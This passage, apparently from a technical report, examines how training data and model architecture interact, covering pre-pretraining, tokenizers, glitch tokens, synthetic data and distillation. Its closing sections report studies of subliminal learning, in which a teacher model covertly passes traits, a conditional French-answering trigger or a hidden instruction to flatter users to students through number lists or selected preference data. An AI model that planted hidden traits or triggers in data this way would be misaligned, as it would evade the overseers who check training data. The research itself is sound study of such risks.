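This calculation assumes that strictly filtered text tolerates repetition as well as ordinary web text does. Lovelace and colleagues give some support for this, since they found that overfitting began after a similar number of passes on FineWeb-Edu as on FineWeb, which is much less heavily filtered. The exact thresholds are less certain, because Qin and colleagues fitted their constants to corpora of at most 30 billion unique tokens and models of at most 600 million parameters.

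## Can training data do the work of architecture?

In the experiments so far, researchers treated the text and the network as having different jobs. The jobs overlap if the right examples can teach a network something a designer would otherwise have to build in.

Suppose a learner has seen a single string, AB, from an unknown artificial language. The language might consist of AB repeated any number of times (AB, ABAB, ABABAB), some A's followed by the same number of B's (AB, AABB, AAABBB), or AB alone. The string fits all three, so what the learner expects next depends on its inductive bias. A neural network's bias comes partly from its architecture, but also from its optimizer, its starting weights and anything it has trained on before.

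### A prior worth ten tosses

With a coin, a built-in preference and a set of examples can be exactly interchangeable. Let p be the coin's probability of landing heads. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it after each toss. A Beta(8,2) prior is proportional to

p^7 × (1 − p)

Its average is 0.8, so this learner expects mostly heads. Now the coin lands heads in 3 of 10 tosses. The probability of those tosses is p^3 × (1 − p)^7, and multiplying it by the prior gives

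p^10 × (1 − p)^8

This is a Beta(11,9) distribution, whose average is 11/20, or 0.55.

A second learner has no prior and simply uses the share of heads, which is 0.3. If someone adds 8 invented heads and 2 invented tails to its data, its estimate becomes

(3 + 8)/(10 + 10) = 0.55

The two learners will also agree after any further tosses. The match is exact because only the numbers of heads and tails matter, and this prior has the same mathematical form as a record of tosses.

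What a neural network learns depends on the order of the examples, the learning rate and the length of training, so two counts can't summarise its data. Training on later examples can also erase what the network learned from earlier ones. No one knows which examples would have the same effect as, say, a preference for nested grammar. Data can still push a network towards a preference, but only experiments can show how far.

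### Symmetry, built in or taught

A cat on the left of a photograph is still a cat if it moves to the right. A convolutional network has this fact built in, because it applies the same small pattern detectors at every position, so shifting the picture shifts their responses. The general property is called equivariance. If f is the network and g is a transformation such as a shift, then

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

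Convolutional networks have this property approximately for shifts but not for rotations, as *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) points out. Developers who want a network to handle rotated pictures can design an architecture with the extra symmetry or use data augmentation, which here means adding rotated copies of the training pictures.

*Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (2020) proves that data augmentation adds nothing once the symmetry is built into the network. If the network is perfectly equivariant and rotation doesn't affect the loss, a rotated example changes the parameters in the same way as the original.

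The two approaches have different drawbacks, though. According to *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (2023), equivariant networks use their parameters efficiently but are generally hard to implement and need a lot of computation to run. Augmentation works with any architecture, but the network needs more training and uses some of its parameters to learn the symmetry. It also learns the symmetry only approximately, and mainly for inputs like its training data, according to *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024). But augmentation is easier to adjust. For example, a data team can keep a 6 from being rotated into a 9 by limiting rotations to a few degrees, without redesigning the network.

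*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares a standard transformer with an equivariant one, which has the symmetries of space built in, at predicting how solid three-dimensional objects move and collide. The equivariant transformer did better when data was scarce, but data augmentation could close the gap if the standard transformer made enough passes through the data. With plentiful data, the equivariant transformer had the lower loss at every compute budget tested, from 10^16 to 10^19 operations.

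That second result is weaker in practice than it looks. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time. The equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently, so a lab that pays by the hour might still prefer the standard one. Developers of scientific models have recently moved away from equivariant architectures. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example. AlphaFold 3 dropped the symmetry constraint built into AlphaFold 2's architecture and used augmentation instead.

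### Distilling a prior into a network

Language has few symmetries as exact as these, so researchers have to guess which preferences would help. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started with a Bayesian prior over artificial languages that favoured those with short descriptions. They transferred it to a recurrent network, an LSTM, as follows:

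1. Draw a language at random from the prior.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on new strings from the same language, and adjust the original network's weights so that its next copy would learn the language better.

After 25,000 languages, the original network had starting weights that let it learn a new language quickly. McCoy and Griffiths tested it on 56 languages it had not seen. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same performance, while the LSTM with the learned starting weights came close to the Bayesian learner.

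The benefit for English was small when data was plentiful. The preparation lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67 for a network trained on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. It lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a much smaller network trained on one thirty-second of that text. We would expect this from the coin example, since ten invented tosses matter less after a thousand real ones.

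When McCoy and Griffiths pooled the 25,000 languages into one dataset and trained on it in the ordinary way, the results were much worse. Transformers also benefited less than LSTMs did. So the same examples produced different biases depending on the training procedure and the architecture, both of which belong to the model recipe.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that McCoy and Griffiths's network acquired a prior. A prior constrains a learner however long it trains, whereas good starting weights only set where training begins. When Tarshish and colleagues trained the network for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, it overfitted on all 56 languages.

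Another test was whether the network had learned to count. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, a string should end once it has as many B's as A's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 A's, the network ended strings correctly up to 38 A's and failed at every length beyond that. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works at any length. The network was an LSTM, which can also represent that rule, so its architecture was not the obstacle.

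Getting from 16 to 38 takes more than memorisation, but it falls well short of learning the rule. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) proposes that the preparation gives the network useful parts, such as rough counters, rather than a general preference for simple languages. This explanation fits the partial success.

A network could get closer to the exactness of the coin example if it trained on tosses from millions of different coins, with each coin's p drawn from the Beta(8,2) distribution. After 3 heads in 10 tosses of a new coin, the best possible predictor for this training set would give heads a probability of 0.55. The network would update its prediction as it read the tosses, without changing its weights. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) applies this idea to text. It trains a transformer on a different artificial language in every sequence, and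 never on natural language. The transformer then learns to predict natural language from the passage it is given. How close such a network comes to the best possible predictor still depends on its architecture and training.

### Brackets before English

A simpler method is to train an ordinary transformer on artificial strings for a short time and then on text. Researchers call the first phase pre-pretraining. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tried four artificial languages:

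| Language | Example | Effect on later learning of English |
|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket, nested | ((())) | Helped |
| Several types, nested | ([{}]) | Helped more |
| Several types that may cross | ([{])} | Helped most |
| A string and its copy | 123123 | Did not help |

Each model had 160 million parameters and trained on about 665 million tokens of web text after the first phase. Training on crossing brackets worked best when it lasted only 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens, and longer training on them did harm.

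Hu and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. Training first on random strings made the model worse than skipping the first phase, so a longer warm-up alone does not explain the benefit. Starting with ordinary text helped less than starting with brackets. Strings with the same short-range statistics as the bracket language, but without its matching rule, also worked less well than real brackets. Hu and colleagues also identified the half of the model's attention heads (the units that look back at earlier tokens) that mattered most for brackets. After the model had trained on English, keeping only those heads preserved its performance much better than keeping a random half.

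In a larger test, a model with 1 billion parameters reached the same loss as ordinary training with 33% fewer tokens (1.10 billion, including the brackets, instead of 1.63 billion).

Hu and colleagues think a good first language must contain nested structure and follow a rule that transformers can reliably learn for strings of any length. The second condition may be unnecessary. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) built a language modelled on theories of human grammar. A simplified version fails this condition but still worked better than crossing brackets.

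### Cellular automata, stacks and logic

Researchers have since tried many other kinds of procedural data, meaning sequences that a simple program generates. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as sorting a list or removing duplicates from it. Models trained first on a tiny amount of this data needed 55% as much natural-language text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without it.

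Jiang and colleagues also trained very small transformers to find one item in a list of 30. Accuracy was about 10% with ordinary training and 98% when the networks were trained on brackets first. The architecture could evidently do the task, but ordinary training had not produced the right weights. Training data can plausibly replace a design change in cases like this.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) first trained language models on grids of cells that change step by step. A small random network sets the rule for each grid, so the language model has to work out a new rule every time. Starting with 164 million tokens of these grids lowered perplexity on text by up to about 6% in models of up to 3 billion parameters. It also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

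Much of that advantage may come from weak baselines. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a gain of 5.4% with the original starting weights. They then drew the initial token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, from a much narrower range. Both models improved, but the text-only model improved more and the gap closed. Earlier studies had also reset the optimizer between the two phases even when both used ordinary text, and Stern and colleagues found that this made the text-only model worse.

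Their main experiments gave every method the same total compute. Using part of it to train on brackets, cellular automata or another artificial language never gave a lower loss on text than using all of it to train on text, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them. When they added the artificial data on top of the normal training instead of replacing part of it, the data helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) also found, in tests across several languages, that bracket training doesn't always help.

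Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion with larger models. They tested crossing brackets with four corpora and three model sizes, and average benchmark scores rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations. At 3 billion parameters, the first phase saved at least 21 billion tokens of text. The benefit appeared only with artificial tasks that made models better at retrieving words from far back in a passage. It did not track the models' grasp of grammar, contrary to what Hu and colleagues' account would suggest.

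The effect also depended on which corpus the model trained on next. With Olmo 3's main mix, brackets lowered the average score by 0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and made no difference at 3 billion. Almost all of the 12 comparisons used single runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

The studies may disagree partly because Stern and colleagues concentrated on loss and Yamaguchi and colleagues on benchmarks. Artificial data may teach particular skills that barely affect loss. For example, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, first trained small models on a simulated stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. These models were no better at predicting text than models without this training, but after fine-tuning they scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require a chain of facts.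 Training on a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, gave no such benefit.

Timing mattered too. Stack training helped less in the middle of the text phase and didn't help at all after it, whereas ten invented coin tosses would have had the same effect at any point.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) report a bigger difference in skills. They trained models of 254 million parameters on formal logic and then on about 100 billion tokens of text. Perplexity was only 1% lower than with text alone, but average accuracy on 17 simple language tasks was 87.4%, against 77.3%. The logic model also reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than the text-only model. However, Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model trained first on artificial data had reached 80%, which favours such models. The 36 billion figure is also rough,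 because the text-only model reached 80% but finished below it, so its score must have fluctuated.

On current evidence, artificial data can give small models useful tendencies and sometimes has lasting effects on larger ones. It is much less clear that it saves compute compared with an ordinary model that has good starting weights. Repeating Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments with the starting weights that Stern and colleagues recommend would help settle whether it does.

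### What no training data can teach

In all these cases, the architecture was capable of the behaviour and the data helped the network learn it. But some computations are beyond a given architecture, whatever data it trains on. For example, Llama and Mamba models perform similarly on short benchmarks, but a recurrent network like Mamba has a fixed-size state, which limits how much text it can recall.

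Tracking something that changes can also exceed a transformer's limits. In a shell game with five different cups, a performer keeps swapping cups and the player has to say where each one ends up. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) connects this game to the standard mathematical problem of combining a long sequence of rearrangements into one.

An ordinary recurrent network, such as an LSTM, can in principle track the order of five cups through any number of swaps. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so the network can store the current order and update it after every swap. A transformer processes all the swaps together, through a fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, but this takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a long enough sequence would need more layers than the transformer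 has.

Ruling out a cleverer shortcut takes a result from complexity theory. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is complete for a class of problems called NC1, which means that every other problem in the class can be converted into it. NC1 contains the problems that simple circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Transformers are more limited. Hu and colleagues note that in one pass they can compute only what a certain logic of counting and comparing can define. This corresponds to a class called TC0, whose circuits have a fixed depth. If a fixed transformer could follow five cups through any number of swaps, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

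The conclusion that transformers can't do this depends on four assumptions:

- NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not, as complexity theorists have generally believed.
- The number of layers stays the same as the input gets longer.
- The precision of the network's arithmetic grows only slowly, with the logarithm of the input's length.
- The network answers in one pass, without writing anything down first.

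The result concerns success at every length, so it doesn't rule out a deep transformer following a few hundred swaps perfectly. More data may well increase the number of swaps a model can follow, but it cannot remove the limit.

Some recurrent designs have similar limits, and *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) shows that Mamba is one of them. Mamba updates each number in its state separately, but tracking a swap requires moving contents from one place to another. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes a small change to the architecture that lets the input determine the whole matrix that updates the state. With this change, which no amount of training text could replace, a single layer learned to combine rearrangements. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives a construction in which a state of four numbers is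 enough to track five objects exactly.

Step-by-step written reasoning removes the fourth assumption. If a transformer writes down the order of the cups after every swap, it needs only the previous line and the next swap to produce the next line, which is a small, fixed calculation. Each token it writes also becomes input for another pass through the network, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the game. However, the model must write at least one order per swap, and a single mistake can make every later line wrong.

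A model has to learn to work this way, and worked examples in its training data can teach it. Data can therefore get a transformer around the limit if the model has room to write out its steps, but it doesn't change what the network can do in one pass. A recurrent network that has already lost part of a long text can't recover it by writing.

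## Which parts of a language model project are both data and model?

The dataset and the network are still easy to tell apart when a designer adds rotated photographs or strings of brackets to a corpus, but other parts of a project are harder to classify. A tokenizer is part of the model, but it is derived from a corpus. Developers also use models to select much of the text that later models train on, and to write some of it.

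Data and model can remain separate even when a model helps to make the dataset. If a lab can train a different network on the finished dataset and get much the same effect, the first model has only added a feedback loop, in which one generation of models influences the next corpus. The distinction blurs when the effect of the data depends on which model is trained on it.

### A tokenizer is a summary of a corpus

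Most tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* works through a tiny corpus that contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The first three merges are:

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
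|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug |

The process stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the builders chose. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the same order, so "bug" becomes "b" and "ug".

The vocabulary depends on the word counts. If "bun" had appeared 16 times instead of 4, the third new token would have been "bun", and "hug" would have stayed split into two tokens.

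The list of merges is therefore a record of the corpus, and Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, found a way to read it. At every step, the pair that the algorithm merged must have been at least as common as any other pair. Let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i (a language, say) in the tokenizer's corpus, and let cᵢ(p) be how often the pair p occurs in a sample of that category. Then for the merged pair m and every other pair p,

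Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

Each merge adds more of these inequalities, and together they leave only a narrow range of possible shares. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer training data was 99% English for GPT-2, 63% code for GPT-3.5, and 39% text in languages other than English for GPT-4o.

The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are a copy of GPT-3.5's. Meta added about 28,000 more, mainly for languages other than English. As a result, text that OpenAI had chosen for a different purpose largely determined how Llama 3 splits the training text that Meta's data team chose.

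A data filter can also limit the model. C4, the dataset T5 was trained on, filters out text with curly brackets. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that T5's tokenizer can't represent these symbols, which makes T5 a poor choice for many programming languages. The filter is the likely cause, since a symbol missing from a tokenizer's corpus normally gets no token.

The tokenizer also influences the training data, because it affects how much text a model is trained on. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and starting weights, but with different tokenizers. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text for the model that processed one byte at a time and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

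The tokenizer can change the mix of languages in the training text. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the researchers drew documents in the same fixed proportions for every tokenizer. Their software packed the documents into sequences of equal length and discarded the text that did not fit, which was between 30% and 44% of the total. What it discarded depended on the tokenizer. Under one tokenizer, Chinese had a 38% larger share of the training text than of the documents drawn. Under a tokenizer built only from English, Tamil's share was 41% smaller. Other packing methods may waste less text, but a data team that sets language proportions needs to check them again after tokenization and packing.

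### Glitch tokens

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (2023) describe finding strings that GPT models seemed unable to repeat. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute", and it turned " TheNitromeFan" into "182". An older GPT-3 model sometimes responded to such strings with insults.

Readers traced several of the strings to Reddit usernames. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of the post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, they point to a forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their names would have been common enough in raw Reddit data to get their own tokens. Comments containing only a number are the kind of text a curator would later filter out.

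The result is a token that hardly ever appears in the model's training data. In many models, training changes a token's input embedding, the numbers that represent it, only when the token appears in the text, although weight decay can also shrink it. A token that never appears ends up with an embedding close to its random starting values or to zero, and the network never learns how to process it.

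Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They used embeddings to find the 2% of tokens in each model that looked least trained. Then they tried prompts that would make a model repeat almost any normal token, and counted the tokens that still got a probability below 1%. Several of the models share a tokenizer but trained on different text:

| Tokenizer | Model | Model's corpus, compared with the tokenizer's | Under-trained tokens |
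|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Similar | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | Less similar | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | The same (the Pile) | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | The same (the Pile) | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | Different | 178 of 993 |

Land and Bartolo confirmed the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although the two models have the same tokenizer. The models differ in other ways too, but this pattern is hard to explain unless the problem comes from a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training corpus, rather than from either alone.

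In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports that GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 still have glitch tokens. They tested every token in two open models, and 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 12% of Qwen3.8 27B's failed at least one of three tasks. However, two of those tasks are spelling a token and counting its characters, which models can get wrong even for familiar words. Land and Bartolo's stricter test typically caught 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary.

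Glitch tokens are also fairly easy to repair. One of the models described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described it as an icon library when the name had a space in it. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same string, without changing the network. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens across ten models. Deleting the glitch tokens' merge rules did harm, because longer tokens depend on them. For example, the tokenizer can't build "Infrastructure" without "rastructure".

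A lab can prevent most of the trouble by building the tokenizer from a sample of the final corpus, but then it can't set the model's vocabulary until the data team has settled the corpus. The tokenizer is more clearly made of data than anything else people normally count as part of the model.

### Models that choose what later models read

Quality classifiers seem similar because they are also models that depend on text and affect what a language model learns. FineWeb-Edu is a complete example of how one works.

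*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reproduces an earlier prompt and reuses it for other languages. Under this prompt, a language model judges how useful a page would be for teaching at school level and adds up points. A page gets one point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. It reaches three points if it is suitable for teaching and introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fifth point is for outstanding pages.

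Penedo and colleagues gave this task to Meta's Llama 3 70B, which scored 460,000 web pages. They trained a small classifier to predict the scores, ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept the pages with a predicted score of at least 3. On held-out pages, the classifier's F1 score was 82%. (F1 combines the share of selected pages that are good with the share of good pages selected.)

The small classifier is there to save money. Running it on all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours, or about $18,000 if a GPU-hour costs $3. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling just FineWeb-Edu, less than a tenth of that text, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million.

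Each step from the prompt to the finished corpus loses some of the prompt's meaning. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia, and the classifier scored them higher in all 26 subject areas, so it responds to style as well as to educational value. People who applied the original prompt gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. They rated the pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, not a random sample. Still, with a cut-off at 3, a difference of that size would determine whether many pages are kept.

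The choice of labelling model also matters. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which builds a German corpus in the same way, compared Llama 3.3 70B with two smaller models from Alibaba and Google. The three models' scores were distributed differently, and the researchers preferred the largest model.

Labs can use their own previous model to help filter training data. According to Meta's 2024 report, the company described its quality requirements to Llama 2's chat model, had it judge web pages, and trained a classifier on the results to help select Llama 3's training data.

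This feedback loop doesn't merge data design with model design, because the filter's output is a list of ordinary web pages that any network can train on. A transformer supplied the labels for FineWeb-Edu, but in experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the dataset's advantage over C4 was at least as large for Mamba models as for Llama models. If the filter mainly selected pages that suit transformers, we would expect the Llama models, which are transformers, to gain more.

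### Text that models write

A model can also write the training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes two methods. In rephrasing, the model rewrites an existing web page, either as clear prose in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, so the facts come from that page. In textbook-style generation, the model writes new material without a source page, so the text can contain only what the model learned in training or makes up.

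Rewriting usually loses some detail. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rephrasing shortened the average document from 1,243 tokens to 708. The researchers mixed the rewritten documents with the originals, which is common practice.

The 2025 study, one of the largest controlled comparisons, compared more than 1,000 models trained on web text, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text alone gave a notably higher loss in many subject areas. The best share of rephrased text varied with model size and the amount of data, but tended towards about 30%.

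The choice of rewriting model seems to matter surprisingly little. The same study found that generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report from the curation firm DatologyAI, likewise found that rephrasers from different model families brought similar benefits, and that a better rephraser did not predict better data. The rewriting instructions and source pages may matter more. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied these separately from the generator and used the best combination to make a public dataset of 486 billion tokens.

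Developers of open models use a lot of synthetic text, though they don't always say how much. Nvidia's first Nemotron-CC corpus (2024) had 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion were synthetic. Microsoft's training mix for Phi-4, from the same year, was 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web text. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens for *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nvidia's public datasets. Those datasets also contain ordinary web text, so Nvidia's synthetic text makes up less than 70% of the total, but Nvidia's decisions about generating text still affect models that other companies build.

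If most competent rephrasers give similar results, a data team can treat the rephraser as one more tool, like an HTML extractor. But rephrasers often aim for the style of Wikipedia, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier gives that style higher scores. The two could reinforce each other, so a lab that used both could fill its corpus with one style of writing without intending to.

### Will models trained on models get worse?

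The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. If each model trains on the previous model's output, the models gradually lose information about real text.

Rare words show how this happens. Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens of real text. A sample of a million tokens will miss it altogether with probability

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

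If a sample of one model's text happens to omit a rare word, a second model that exactly reproduced the sample's frequencies would give that word a probability of zero. It would never write the word, so later models trained only on its text could not learn it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the end point as total collapse, where the model puts all its probability on a single token. Real language models generalise rather than just copy frequencies, so they would lose rare words less abruptly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk of the model's parameters, which move away from their true values faster if the training method is biased.

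This argument assumes that each generation's text replaces the text before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) asks what happens if the real text stays and the synthetic text accumulates beside it. For linear regression, a model simple enough to solve exactly, the extra error after n generations is

replacing the data: c × n

accumulating the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

where c depends on the noise and on the amount of data. After ten generations the error is 10c in the first case and about 1.55c in the second. However long the second process continues, the error stays below 1.65c, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total.

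Synthetic text can do harm even when the real text is kept. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model can accumulate so much synthetic data that it does worse than one trained only on real data. The 2025 scaling study, which covered only one generation, found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but when the mixture contained textbook-style text, it found patterns that the theory of collapse predicts.

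Model collapse is a reason to keep good archives of human writing and to limit the share of synthetic text in training data. It would affect any network trained on the depleted text, so it has little bearing on whether data and model are separate.

### Distillation

The simplest form of distillation trains a student model on text that a teacher model has written. A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary loss depends only on the probability that the student gives to the token that actually came next. If q(v) is the student's probability for token v and p(v) is the teacher's, the distillation loss at each position is

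−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher continues "The cat slept on the" with "sofa" 60% of the time, "mat" 30% and "roof" 10%. A sampled text contains only one of these words, while the probabilities give the student all three in the right proportions.

In distillation, choosing the training data includes choosing a model, because a particular teacher model computes the targets. This is true even if the passages come from the web. The student's designers often use the teacher's tokenizer too, since otherwise someone has to translate between the two models' vocabularies.

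A teacher model can pass on more to a student model than its text appears to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

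In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a teacher model's preference for owls passed to a student through lists of numbers when both came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The same list of numbers can therefore pass on the preference to one model but not to another.

### Why the reader matters

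Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect through steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a network's internal values in order to push its behaviour in one direction. According to their account, the transfer has three stages:

1. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal values in roughly one direction.
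2. That shift makes the teacher talk about owls, and as a side effect it slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes.
3. The easiest way for a student with nearly the same weights to predict those numbers is to learn the same shift, and a liking for owls comes with it.

The side effect in the second stage depends on chance details of how one network was trained. In another network, the direction that represents owls would affect numbers differently, so training on the numbers would not lead that network to learn it.

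Several experiments support this. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference. Preferences also did not transfer for animals whose vectors failed to change the original model's answers, such as raccoons and frogs. They also found that Qwen's steering vectors helped Qwen predict its own numbers, but OLMo's steering vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

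The alignment term in Wang and colleagues' one-step formula shows the same thing more generally. It compares the gradient on the training text with the gradient on the test text, and both gradients depend on the network's weights as well as on the words. If the training text is the numbers and the test text is sentences praising owls, the gradients may point in similar directions in models closely related to the teacher and be unrelated in other models.

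Students can also acquire skills from unrelated data, and a single steering vector doesn't fully explain this. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count the letters in lists of words, then trained a student of the same base model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they could find reached only 48.8%.

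In a harder test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. Students trained on the teacher's unrelated writing learned only the format of the answers. The teacher's probabilities evidently convey more of what it learned than its words do. Students trained on its probabilities for the same kind of text explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted directly to the task.

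Other students learned conditional behaviour. One teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on numbers generated by that teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never for prompts with a man's name.

### How robust is the effect?

These experiments mostly use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of the addition. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer is strongest at intermediate ranks and disappears when all the weights are trained. The transfer also depends on the system prompt, the instruction at the start of a conversation. A student that had acquired a preference for wolves named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training,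 but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The untrained model named them in 8.9%.

Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only in low-rank training. Plain gradient descent failed to transfer the preference, but an optimizer that scales each parameter's updates separately succeeded. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel. That seems right for anyone who wants to use it, but the fragility also means that the effect depends even more on the model recipe. What a model learns from the numbers depends on its starting weights, on the optimizer and on how much of the network is allowed to change.

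When the transfer occurs, it can last. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains of ten models, each trained only on numbers from the one before. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 55.6% in the first student to 21.1% in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. They had picked two of the three chains because those teachers' outputs passed the filter at a high rate, so the effect might fade sooner in other chains.

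All of this concerns fine-tuning. A new model that starts from random weights shares no trained base with the model that generated its corpus, so pretraining on synthetic text probably carries much less of this risk. The risk is greater when a lab continues training a model on text from a closely related model.

### Hidden effects that any model can pick up

Some hidden effects cross between models. According to Vo and colleagues, Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a trait can pass to a different architecture through natural language, and suggested that earlier attempts mostly failed because they used numbers.

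Their method doesn't even require the teacher to write anything. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains, it selects from existing preference data, in which each prompt x comes with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. The teacher scores each pair with and without a hidden instruction s, such as an order to flatter the user:

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

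A high w means the instruction makes the teacher favour the better answer more strongly. A student trained on pairs selected this way becomes more flattering, even if it is a different model from the teacher.

Scores alone can have a similar effect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers, each scored once by a judge model, still acquired the judge's hidden trait. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges.

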